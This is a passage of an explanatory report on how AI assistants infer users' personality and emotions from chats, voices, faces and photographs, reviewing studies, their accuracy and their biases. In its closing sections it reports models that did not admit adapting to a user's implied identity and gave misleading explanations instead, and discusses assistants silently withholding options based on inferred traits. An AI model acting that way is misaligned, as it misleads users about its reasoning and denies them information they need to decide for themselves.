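Training probably does improve accuracy, even if the exact figures don't hold up. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports, from a large set of written personality assessments, that fine-tuned language models agreed most with people's self-reports and models not trained for the task agreed least. An assistant that forms an impression of a user while answering a question is like the models without that training. But a company could persuade some of its users to take a personality test, use the results to train a much more accurate model, and apply it to everyone else.

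### Long chat histories

An assistant with a memory can draw on months of conversation. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 668 people, totaling 62,090 chats. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three levels on each trait. It beat random guessing in several cases but not all. One of the clearest improvements was for extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline.

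That 44% is a relative gain, so a baseline of 40% correct, for example, would rise to about 58%. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy overall was 61%, and that the model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability, was less accurate on conscientiousness, and improved with longer histories.

If the three levels were about equally common, a random guess would be right about 33% of the time, and a correlation of .3 would correspond to about 42% accuracy. An accuracy of 61% would then be a strong result, but it would be much weaker if most users fell in the middle level. It is also the highest figure among several traits and kinds of chat, and the highest of many results is usually partly due to luck.

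Averaging would explain why longer histories help, but it only reduces errors that vary from one conversation to the next. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a Llama model infer the gender, age and country of 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which users stated these outright. Most of the information about gender and country was already present in the first 5% of a history, but the model misclassified half of the women as men and identified none of the users aged 45 or over. It associated technical questions with men and contemporary interests with youth, so a year of coding conversations from a woman would only add more of the same misleading evidence. Personality estimates could go wrong in the same way, for example if a model treats every blunt message as a sign of low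 agreeableness.

### Why the results differ so much

To support an accurate estimate, the text has to contain something relevant to personality. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals little about how someone treats their friends, which is probably why the covert assessor did so much better than the ordinary assistant. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* similarly notes that scoring gets worse when job applicants give a chatbot short answers with little context.

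Personal material can be enough for a model to estimate someone's personality without asking them any questions. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's personalities from video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by people who know the person usually do, and they also matched or exceeded other benchmarks.

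The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, a press release about this work, suggests that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends. According to a passage further down in the same release, the study didn't test the models against friends' or family's judgments, so the comparison relies on other research. An experiment with 155 Czech participants, summarized by Di Cursi and colleagues, made a direct comparison using four short letters from each person. The participants' partners and two outside raters consistently beat GPT-4. GPT-4 is an older model and was working from letters of complaint and apology, so the result doesn't refute Wright's, but it is a reason to be cautious about the press release's claim.

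It is harder to explain why untrained models could infer so little about personality from the 518 interviews, which were also long and personal. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people reveal more when they talk freely than when they answer set questions. Another possibility is that many of the interviews concerned injuries, illness or frightening events. Almost anyone sounds distressed when describing those, so distress in the transcript may reflect the event more than the person. Nobody has tested this, but the job-offer user's messages present the same difficulty.

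Longer text improves personality estimates, but only up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only the first hundred or so tokens of an interview, correlations for most traits were below .06. With 1,000 tokens, they rose to about .2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and they were no higher with the full transcripts. The job-offer user's few worried messages are closer in length to the hundred-token excerpts.

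The choice of ground truth, the score against which researchers check a prediction, may matter even more. Nearly all of these studies use self-report, so they measure how well a model's estimates match people's descriptions of themselves. In *Unpacking the Validity*, the correlations averaged .83 when researchers trained the models to predict ratings of the text itself. Krzemińska and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar result, in which ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures correlated at .76 to .87 with the combined ratings of human judges. Agreement was higher for the more famous people.

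Models therefore seem good at judging how someone comes across, and much less good at judging how that person would answer a questionnaire.

Noise in the questionnaire also lowers the correlations. The two openness items in the interview study had an internal consistency of only .43, which would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about .66. But this noise can't reduce a good judge's correlation to zero, so it explains only a small part of the poor results.

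Accuracy also varies with the model and the instructions it is given. Wright and colleagues got the best agreement by averaging all seven models' scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped with the interviews. Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and found no combination of model and instructions that was consistently reliable. Adding detailed descriptions of each trait produced fewer unusable answers but made the models more likely to attribute the trait to everyone.

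According to *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, chatbots that read people's descriptions of themselves rated the writers' openness and self-esteem higher than human readers did. In the 2024 chat experiment, however, GPT-4 tended to rate people lower on most traits than they rated themselves. Because the bias can go in either direction, developers can't correct it by subtracting a standard amount.

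Models also don't infer any one trait well in every setting. Conscientiousness was the easiest trait to infer from the interviews but the hardest from the ChatGPT histories. Extraversion was the easiest in the 20 guided conversations, but Di Cursi and colleagues found it among the most difficult. To find out whether an assistant can judge neuroticism from its users' chats, a developer would have to test that assistant on those chats. GPT-5 mini's results give no sign that newer models automatically do better at this task, though it is a small model from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may outperform every model in these studies.

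### What a correlation of .3 means for one user

Suppose an assistant's estimates of neuroticism correlate with users' real scores at .3. This is generous for a single ordinary conversation. Suppose also that both the estimates and the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that the assistant puts a user on the correct side of the median, meaning the more neurotic or the less neurotic half, is

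$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For *r* = .3 this gives 60%, where a coin toss gives 50%.

The formula can be explained by drawing the real score and the estimate as two arrows from the same point, with an angle between them whose cosine is *r*. The arrows would coincide if the estimate were perfect and be at right angles if it were worthless. Each user is a dot that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the starting point. A line through that point, at right angles to each arrow, separates "high" users from "low" ones, with the high users on the side the arrow points to. The two measures disagree about the users who fall in the two wedges between these lines, and the wedges' share of the circle is the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. For *r* = .3 the angle is about 72.5 degrees, so the assistant gets 40% of users wrong.

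The assistant does worse when it tries to pick out extreme cases. Suppose it flags the tenth of users with the highest neuroticism estimates, perhaps to give them extra reassurance. Out of 1,000 users it flags 100, but only about 22 of them belong to the most neurotic tenth, and about 29 are calmer than the median user. It also misses about 78 of the 100 most neurotic users.

The same calculation for some of the other correlations gives:

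| Correlation | Where a figure like this came from | Correct side of the median | Flagged users who really are in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| .12 | GPT-4 as an ordinary assistant | 54% | 14% |
| .30 | Facebook posts, roughly | 60% | 22% |
| .44 | GPT-4 as a covert assessor | 65% | 29% |
| .72 | Best result after training, for conscientiousness | 76% | 49% |

Even in the last row, half of the flagged users don't belong in the flagged group. Some of these mistakes come from the questionnaire, since a noisy test also puts some people in the wrong group. Whatever the cause, an assistant can't tell which users it has misjudged. If it leaves the start-up out of its answer because it has flagged the user with the job offer as highly neurotic, it will usually be treating them as more anxious than they are.

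### Why weak estimates can still be worth using on a crowd

Even a correlation of .3 can be useful to an advertiser. Suppose a company has a million users and an advertisement that works only on the most neurotic tenth. If it shows the advertisement to 100,000 users at random, it reaches about 10,000 people in that tenth. If it instead chooses the 100,000 users with the highest estimated neuroticism, it reaches about 22,000, more than doubling its response for the same price. The other 78,000 people are misjudged, but each mistake wastes only one advertisement.

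This is why a method can be too weak to advise one person and still be useful to someone who wants to influence many. According to Desmarais, Cögendez and colleagues consider the risk to any individual quite small but warn of "major risks at large scale", such as disinformation campaigns that use personality data. Krzemińska and colleagues make a similar but more benign point about call centres, where a measure too unstable to guide the response to one caller can still help a company find out which kinds of conversation leave customers dissatisfied.

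Averaging over many users cancels out only random errors. If a model rates women as more anxious because of a stereotype, it will do so for all of them, and the average over a million women will be just as biased as the individual scores.

### Why "that's exactly me" proves little

People are poor judges of whether a personality profile describes them accurately, so asking them is not a reliable way to check one. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then handed them all the same profile, which he had compiled largely from an astrology book. Each student thought it was an individual result, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5.

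People often accept general personality descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Many statements about personality are true of almost everybody. Most people are sociable on some occasions and reserved on others, for example, and most have doubted a big decision. Readers think of an example from their own lives and take it as evidence that the profile describes them in particular. Praise makes a description easier to accept, so a chatbot's habit of rating people favourably could make its profiles more convincing without making them more accurate.

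Matšenas and colleagues found something similar with scores instead of vague prose. Participants rated the accuracy of two sets of their Big Five results, one from the chats and one from a standard questionnaire. Both sets received an average accuracy rating of about 4 out of 5. But the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion, and because the correlations between methods were .38 to .58, many people must have received noticeably different results on other traits too. People who considered one set accurate also tended to consider the other accurate, so the ratings seem to depend partly on how willing someone is to accept a description of themselves.

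The same caution applies when users rate the traits that an assistant has inferred from their own chats.

Susan Schneider recognized herself in the paragraph that GPT-4 wrote about her, but she had no paragraph about another philosopher to compare it with. A better test would be to show each user several profiles, including their own, and ask them to pick out theirs.

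## What voices and faces reveal about emotion and personality

An assistant can receive a user's tone of voice through the microphone and their facial expressions through the camera. Programs that estimate emotion from signals like these are much older than assistants such as ChatGPT. Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, named the field affective computing in 1995. Some systems in the field also measure heart rate or pupil size, but an ordinary assistant mostly has sound and video to work with.

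### How sound or video becomes a label

A traditional system needs features, labels and a classifier. Features are measurements of the recording. For a voice, they include pitch, loudness, speed and pause length. For a face, many researchers use the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle movements called action units. One action unit raises the corners of the lips, and another raises the cheeks, which wrinkles the skin beside the eyes.

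Labels are words such as "angry" or "calm" attached to example recordings. A label may come from the emotion an actor was playing, from observers who watched the recording, or from the person in it. The classifier is a program that learns which features tend to go with which label and then labels new recordings.

A 2024 experiment, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, shows the feature step on a large scale. The researchers used 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to things. Their software took one frame per second and cut out the face, and a neural network estimated 36 kinds of movement, including 31 action units and gestures such as putting a hand over the face. The researchers averaged each estimate over the whole video, which gave them 36 numbers per reaction. These numbers describe only movement, and the researchers compared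 them with what the participants said they had felt.

Newer multimodal models take in sound and images directly, so they don't need a separate list of features. They can write that the user sounds tense. But they also learned from examples that somebody had labelled or described, so the source of those labels and descriptions still matters.

Suppose the job-offer user phones the assistant, talking fast in a high voice, and a classifier returns "fear, 70%". If observers supplied the training labels, the 70% is roughly the chance that an observer would call the recording fearful. The user may be afraid, excited, or just in a hurry to catch a train.

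### The expression, the emotion and the trait

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which preschool children expected a reward for finishing a task. Each child received a beautifully wrapped but disappointing gift, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. The children smiled and said thank you when facing the smiling adult who had given it to them, but they also often looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about it.

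A classifier that had learned from observers' labels would probably call these children happy. If the observers checking its answers saw only the smiles, they would agree, and the developer could report near-perfect accuracy for a system that was wrong about how almost every child felt. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers often describe this kind of agreement as accuracy. A claim that a system "recognizes emotion" could refer to any of the following:

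| What the system estimates | What to check it against | The child with the sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| The expression shown | Labels from observers or trained coders | Smiling |
| The emotion felt | The person's own report, or other behaviour | Disappointed |
| A lasting trait | A questionnaire, or ratings by people who know the person | Unknown, since one smile is hardly any evidence |

Personality researchers similarly distinguish apparent personality, the traits observers attribute to someone, from actual personality. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) notes that the two need not match, but that apparent traits largely determine how others treat people. This matters for the studies of faces and pay described below.

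### The dispute over facial expressions

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how people's faces express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They concluded that people make the expected face, such as a scowl for anger, more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer an emotion from a face alone. Many people believe that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, and emotion-recognition products relied on this. In 2019 Microsoft's service still described the emotions it detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated" through particular expressions.

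Their main evidence on what faces people make is a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The intensity of the expected expression correlated with measures of the emotion at .32 on average, and people who experienced an emotion made the expected expression only 19% of the time. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later analysis by the same researchers, put the average co-occurrence at 13% in studies that had coded full expressions.

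Two field studies of judo winners found similar results. Only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks, which many psychologists consider a sign of genuine happiness. Whether winners smiled this way depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

An assistant has to reason in the opposite direction, from the face to the emotion, so it also matters how often people make the same face for other reasons. Suppose someone is angry in 50 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 19% of them, or about 10. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 950 moments, perhaps while concentrating or squinting into the sun, that adds about 48 scowls, and only one scowl in six comes from anger. If they scowl in just 1% of the other moments, about half of their scowls come from anger. Barrett and colleagues note that most published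 studies don't report this second rate, so it's unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

Posed expressions make the link between faces and emotions look stronger than it is. People asked to show how they look when angry or afraid make faces much closer to the stereotypes than the ones they make spontaneously. Even professional actors' expressions vary a good deal when they respond to a detailed situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that, out of 13 categories of emotion, actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. A classifier trained on textbook poses may therefore do well on similar poses but badly on users' spontaneous expressions.

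Observers also rely on context to interpret expressions. *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression takes on a different meaning once the reader learns that she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open. People in different cultures may also disagree about the same face. According to Barrett and colleagues, Western textbooks label a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat.

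Other psychologists defend the traditional link between emotions and facial expressions. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy argue that Durán and Fernández-Dols misread their own results. They estimate that the link is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the combined effects reported in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social behaviour.

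Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of .32 is large for a psychology study and is good evidence that expressions and emotions are connected. But an assistant has to decide how to answer one user, and for a single person, that correlation puts an estimate on the correct side of the median about 60% of the time, by the same formula used for estimates from text.

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner use much larger datasets to defend the view that people across cultures share common expressions. They and researchers at Google used a neural network to label expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries (Google Research, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, 2021). *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) reports that each of the 16 expressions tended to appear in particular contexts,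 and that these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is strong evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. But the study links expressions to situations, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. Someone who gets a disappointing gift at a party may smile to be polite, without feeling happy.

The 2024 experiment with 45,231 reactions fills part of that gap because it used participants' own reports. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. However, *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* compares earlier work by Cowen and Keltner with its authors' own and shows that different methods can produce very different numbers of such dimensions. It also cites Barrett's objection that Cowen and Keltner's statistical technique favours the emotion categories the researchers started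 with. Cowen later founded Hume AI, a company that sells voice technology designed to respond to emotion.

Overall, the evidence supports using a face as one clue among several. An assistant that sees a user frown and hears them describe a missed deadline has more information than one that only sees the frown.

### Personality from photographs

Even if a face is a weak guide to what someone feels now, there are reasons to expect some connection between faces and personality. Genes and hormones influence both faces and behaviour, people treat each other differently because of their looks, and years of frowning may leave wrinkles.

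The best-known test is *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social media and collected usable photographs and answers to a 75-item questionnaire from 12,447 of them. One neural network reduced each photograph to 128 numbers that stay much the same across different pictures of the same person. A second network, with separate versions for men and women, learned to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers.

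The second network's predictions for 1,245 people it wasn't trained on correlated with their self-reported traits at .24 on average. The correlations ranged from .14 for openness in women to .36 for conscientiousness in men. The system would correctly rank two random people on a trait 58% of the time.

Kachur and colleagues' network achieved a correlation of .24, which is within the range of −.01 to .29 that the studies they cite report for strangers. They nevertheless write that it outperforms the average person who meets a stranger face to face. Several of the researchers worked for companies, including BestFitMe, and the team suggests uses such as matching customers with products and personalizing how computers interact with people.

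### What else is in the picture

The correlations are probably real, but they may not come from the shape of the face. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that lighting, camera angle, make-up and slight expressions could carry information, and that they can't separate the effects of these from those of facial features.

Their instructions may have created one such cue. The researchers asked participants to upload several photographs, facing the camera in good light, with a neutral expression and no make-up. A conscientious person is more likely to follow instructions carefully, so a network could predict conscientiousness partly from how well someone had followed them. This would help explain why conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict. The researchers removed expressive, tilted and low-quality pictures, which should have weakened the effect but may not have eliminated it.

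The network may also have relied on cues to age. The participants were between 18 and 60, and people tend to become more conscientious from early adulthood to middle age. If age and conscientiousness correlated at .2 in this group, a network that did nothing but estimate age perfectly would reach a correlation of .2 with conscientiousness. Kachur and colleagues trained the network separately on men and women, which prevented it from succeeding just by recognizing a person's sex, but they don't describe a similar precaution for age.

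Kachur and colleagues summarize an experiment that used three-dimensional facial scans, which are more controlled than ordinary photographs. The correlations were .11 to .21 for 405 men and only −.06 to .11 for 429 women. That fits the idea that much of the information in ordinary photographs comes from grooming and presentation. But the scan model was also trained on far fewer people, so it may have been less accurate for that reason.

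Researchers have also had little luck finding a single feature responsible. Several had linked the ratio of a face's width to its height with aggression and risk-taking. Michal Kosinski tested this ratio against the Big Five scores of 1,692 people and other self-reported tendencies, and found that it did not predict them (*Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies*, 2024).

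Some of the useful cues in profile pictures are clearly the user's choices. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) summarizes a study of over 66,000 Twitter users in which conscientious people more often showed their faces and neurotic people tended not to. Features of the pictures predicted conscientiousness with a correlation of .19. But the researchers had estimated each user's personality from tweets, not from a questionnaire, so the correlation only measures how well two automated estimates agreed.

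*Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023) reports that political orientation remained predictable from expressionless faces after the researchers controlled for demographics and self-presentation. Links to personality might also remain after similar controls, but the source of the signal still matters for an assistant. If the signal comes from camera quality, a user's inferred traits could change when they buy a new phone, and if it comes from age, the assistant would be treating older people differently while attributing the difference to personality.

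### Photographs and the pay of MBA graduates

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied a later version of Kachur's system to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 graduates of American MBA programmes. They called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5" and used them to predict careers.

The researchers worked out which combination of the five scores went with higher pay, and compared the 20% of graduates with the most favourable combination against the 20% with the least favourable. In their first job after the degree, men in the top group earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom group, and women in the top group earned 11.8% more than women in the bottom group. Controlling for race, age, attractiveness, features of the photograph and business school reduced the differences to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the Black–White pay gap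 in the same data was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. In a 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues add that people earned more when their photo-based traits matched the demands of their occupation.

Because the sample is so large, chance is an unlikely explanation for the main result. It is less clear that the result concerns personality.

The graduates' personality scores are predictions from photographs, not test results, and the original version of the system that produced them correlated with questionnaires at .24. The predicted traits also relate to each other differently than self-reported traits do. Among the men in Kachur's study, those who rated themselves as more agreeable also tended to rate themselves as more conscientious (r = .41), but among the male MBA graduates, the photo-based scores for those two traits correlate at −.30. Conscientiousness and openness were slightly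 negatively related in the men's questionnaires (−.12) but strongly positively related in the graduates' photo-based scores (.64). Differences between MBA graduates and Russian volunteers seem unlikely to explain gaps this large. The scores may measure something about faces or photographs that only partly overlaps with the traits they are named after.

The pay figures are estimates too, calculated by the data company Revelio Labs from job titles, employers, locations, experience and seniority. If two people have the same job title at the same firm but one negotiates a much higher salary, most of the difference won't appear in the data. The study is therefore better evidence of which jobs people get than of what they individually earn.

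Guenzel and colleagues also compared two photographs of each of 273 people, one from LinkedIn and one from a student directory, taken about eight years apart on average. The scores were fairly consistent, with slopes of .57 to .69, which they present as validation of the method. This consistency makes lighting and camera quality less likely explanations for the scores, but bone structure and complexion also stay much the same over eight years, so a system that measured only those features and labeled them extraversion would also produce consistent scores.

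Employers also see faces, and if interviewers think a certain face looks energetic, its owner may get better offers regardless of how energetic they are. The photo-based scores would then predict pay because they track apparent personality. Controlling for attractiveness doesn't rule this out, because a face can look competent or dominant without being beautiful. Guenzel and colleagues treat how others perceive a person as a separate question and don't address it. They also say they aren't recommending the method for hiring, partly because applicants who worked to change their personality would still have the same face.

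An assistant that gave career advice on this basis could make the problem worse. It might steer the user in the job-offer example towards the insurance company because people with similar faces tend to have jobs like that, even if the reason they have those jobs is that employers misjudged them.

### Video and speech

Much of the research on video and speech predicts apparent personality, the traits strangers see in a person, because researchers can collect strangers' impressions far more cheaply than questionnaires from the people recorded. The First Impressions dataset, released for a competition in 2016, contains 10,000 YouTube clips, each about 15 seconds long, of people talking to the camera. Paid online workers compared pairs of clips and chose, for example, which person seemed friendlier.

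The winning system's score of 91% is less impressive than it sounds next to the results from photographs. The score was one minus the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and most ratings were near the middle, so a program that gave every speaker the average rating would have scored nearly 90%. Even a perfect score would only have meant that the system agreed with strangers who had watched for 15 seconds.

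In 2012, Gelareh Mohammadi and Alessandro Vinciarelli asked 11 people who didn't speak French to judge the personalities of speakers in 640 short clips from French-language radio, so that only the sound of the voice could influence them. Using features such as pitch, energy and speaking rate, a computer correctly predicted roughly 60% to 70% of the time whether the judges would rate a speaker above or below average on a trait. Computers can therefore predict the impression a voice creates, but the study doesn't show whether that impression is correct, because nobody compared the ratings with the speakers' own questionnaires.

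Some video studies do use the person's own personality score, but they can be very small. *Identifying Big Five personality traits based on facial behavior analysis* (Cai and Liu, 2022) used 82 samples of facial movement and reported, among other findings, that movement between the right jawline and the chin was negatively related to agreeableness. With 82 samples, a correlation needs to reach only about .22 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A study that compares many points on the face with five traits will find several correlations of that size by chance, so this one should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

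### Culture, accent and recording quality

A modern assistant has an advantage over the systems that Barrett and colleagues criticized because it can combine a face or voice with the conversation, which provides some of the context that a photograph alone lacks. To use this context, it needs information about how people tend to feel in a given situation, which depends partly on culture.

*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tests AI models with situations and images that evoke different emotions in different cultures. The test covered seven languages, and the models did better in English and Spanish than in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili. They also did worse when the test included images than when it used text alone. Models designed for many languages performed more evenly across languages, despite being smaller.

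*ArtECulture* (2026) tests models on which emotions works of art evoke in people from different cultures. It found that the models' cultural knowledge was centred on the West and that the language of the question alone couldn't explain the gaps between cultures. Further training on examples improved results for all three cultures in one test, so developers can reduce the gaps. Both benchmarks show that the background knowledge models need to interpret a frown or a silence is less dependable for some users than for others, though neither has models read a user's own face or voice.

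Voice assistants also have difficulty with accents and dialects. Microsoft cites a March 2020 study in which speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. The company admitted that its testing before release hadn't properly covered the diversity of people's speech. Systems have improved since then, but misheard words in a transcript can still make a clear speaker look disorganized to an assistant judging personality, and an assistant that judges from the sound itself may mistake an accent's normal intonation for boredom or irritation.

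Disability can cause similar mistakes. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement and makes the voice quieter and flatter, without making the person any less interested or friendly. Someone who stutters may pause for reasons unrelated to anxiety. An average accuracy figure can hide these errors because people with such conditions are a small part of most test groups. Developers have to test the system on them separately to know how it treats them.

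Poor recordings can cause errors that look like bias, and they sometimes cause actual bias. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* reports that some errors its customers had blamed on unfairness came from pictures that were too dark or blurry. It adds that poor pictures can be more common in some demographic groups. These errors were in matching faces to identities, but a bad microphone or a dim room could distort an estimate of mood just as easily. Unlike a trait, poor lighting is something an assistant could check by asking the user to move closer to the light.

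### Why Microsoft withdrew emotion inference

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop estimating emotions. The feature closed to new customers on June 21, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to stop using it. The company also withdrew estimates of gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and make-up.

Microsoft's reasons closely follow the scientific dispute. The company cited the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are and the difficulty of generalizing from expressions to emotions across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also worried about privacy, and that customers might use the estimates to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It kept the technology in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind users. A blind user may well want to hear that a friend is smiling. The app is then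 reporting an expression, which computers can identify much more reliably than a feeling, and the user has asked for it.

The Emotional AI Lab, a research group, points out in its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment. Some laws now restrict emotion recognition as well, but a general-purpose assistant with a microphone and a camera can respond to a user's frown without a separate emotion recognition product. It is much harder to stop a model that has learned from millions of human conversations from reacting to a shaky voice than it is to stop selling a classifier.

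## The case for adapting without saying so

People slow down when they hear a shaky voice and keep things short with someone who looks rushed, and they rarely mention that they are doing so. The best argument for letting assistants adapt silently starts from this habit:

1. People adjust to one another without announcing it, and there is usually nothing wrong with that.
2. An assistant's adjustments are similar in the ways that matter.
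3. These adjustments benefit the user.
4. So an assistant may make them without telling the user.

The argument has force because a rule against all silent adaptation would require an assistant to explain itself before it could be gentle with someone who is upset. But each premise is true of only some adaptations.

### What people change without saying so

Much of this adjustment isn't deliberate. Psychologists call the unconscious copying of another person's behaviour the chameleon effect, and Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, describe it as a social glue that builds rapport. People in conversation also drift towards each other's use of small words such as pronouns and articles, and pairs who match more tend to get on better, according to research on language style matching summarized in *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025). People can't announce adjustments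 they don't notice making. Announcing a deliberate adjustment can defeat its purpose. Saying "You strike me as an anxious person, so I'll speak gently" would make most people more anxious.

People are less forgiving about silent changes to what they are offered or told. Suppose an estate agent decides from a couple's clothes that they can't afford a garden, and never shows them a house with one. The couple would be angry to find out, partly because they could have corrected her if she had told them what she assumed. Until the 1960s, many American doctors kept a cancer diagnosis from patients who they thought couldn't cope with it. They meant well, but the profession has largely abandoned the practice because patients needed the facts to make their own decisions.

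So the first premise supports softening the tone for the job-offer user, but not leaving out the start-up, which is much closer to what the estate agent did.

### How an assistant differs from a friend

If a friend misjudges someone, that person's other friends will probably make different mistakes. An assistant can make the same mistake about everyone who writes in a certain way, and switching to another assistant may not help. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested five fairly small models on matched conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped hints about their race, gender or age, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black, or a child, significantly changed the recommendations of all five models. Hints that the user was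 White changed none of them, possibly because the models' usual recommendations already resembled what they would give a White user.

Friends also forget, or change their minds the next time they meet, while a stored note such as "has been feeling lonely at times" stays the same until something revises it. The note can also leak, or pass to a new owner if the company is sold.

Another difference is that an assistant's commercial motive is harder to see. The company behind it may earn more if the user stays longer, subscribes or buys something. Human professionals have interests too, and Xing and colleagues cite research suggesting that mimicry wins favour for the person doing it. But customers know that a salesperson is trying to sell them something, and can discount the charm. An assistant that discusses health, marriage and job offers in the same friendly voice doesn't give users any similar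 sign that its friendliness may serve a commercial purpose.

Perhaps the most important difference is that people in conversation can read each other. If the job-offer user's sister lowered her voice and began choosing her words carefully, the user would notice and could say, "I'm fine, just tell me." With an assistant, the user sees one answer and doesn't know what a calmer person would have received. Asking the assistant whether it adapted may not help. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites earlier work in which models didn't admit to adapting to a user's implied identity and gave misleading explanations of their answers instead.

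An assistant is easier to check than a friend in one respect, because a user can turn off its memory, open a new chat and ask again in different words. But a user would have little reason to do this unless they already suspected that the assistant was adapting to them.

These differences don't matter much if the worst outcome is an unneeded kind sentence, but they do if the assistant changes the substance of its advice, because the user then has to notice the change and object, and usually can't.

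### Can a language model avoid inferring anything?

A defender of silent adaptation might argue that adaptation is unavoidable. A language model computes its reply from the user's words, and those words carry information about the user. Even a bland reply suits some people better than others. If an assistant can't avoid adapting, it makes little sense to require it to ask permission.

There is good evidence that adaptation is hard to switch off. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play users with strong personalities, such as "chronically cynical", in conversations with seven models, and gave the models a Big Five questionnaire before and after. The models' scores moved towards the user's. In one model tracked message by message, most of the change came in the first few exchanges. In a separate test, telling the chatbot not to imitate or be influenced by the user's personality made no significant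 difference. Yan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping.

But the objection confuses responding to what the user wrote with making a decision based on a trait label. When the user with the job offer writes "I can't sleep", the assistant can acknowledge the lost sleep and deal with the Friday deadline first. The user can see the reason in their own message, and the adjustment applies only to that occasion. If the assistant instead concludes "high in neuroticism" and leaves the start-up out of its answer, the user can't see the reason, and a stored label may go on affecting later answers.

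Assistants seem to lose little by working without a personality label. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' simulated hotel and restaurant bookings, only the version that adapted to customers' behaviour without a label got significantly better at meeting their requirements and giving them the information they asked for. The version with the label improved customers' presumed satisfaction mainly when the trait was easy to see anyway (a rank correlation of .69 across traits, compared with .13 for the version without the label). For introverted customers and those low in openness, whose traits hardly showed, having the correct label was worse than having no information.

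The comparison is imperfect because the version without the label still received descriptions of all the possible traits and may have picked one itself. Responding to "I can't sleep" and estimating how anxious the user is may not be clearly separate processes inside a neural network.

Even so, "unavoidable" is too strong. For each pair of conversations, Yan and colleagues measured how much the hints changed the model's internal activity at the layers that mattered most. Where the hints had a clear effect, larger internal changes generally went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to .87. The researchers then removed the activity associated with a hint while three of the models wrote their answers. This reduced the hint's influence at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, and largely preserved the model's scores on general tests. Removing one kind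 of hint without disturbing the others worked only for some models and attributes.

Even if developers can't prevent every inference, they can choose not to store trait labels, add them to the model's instructions, or let them determine which options a user sees.

### Mirroring, stereotypes and flattery

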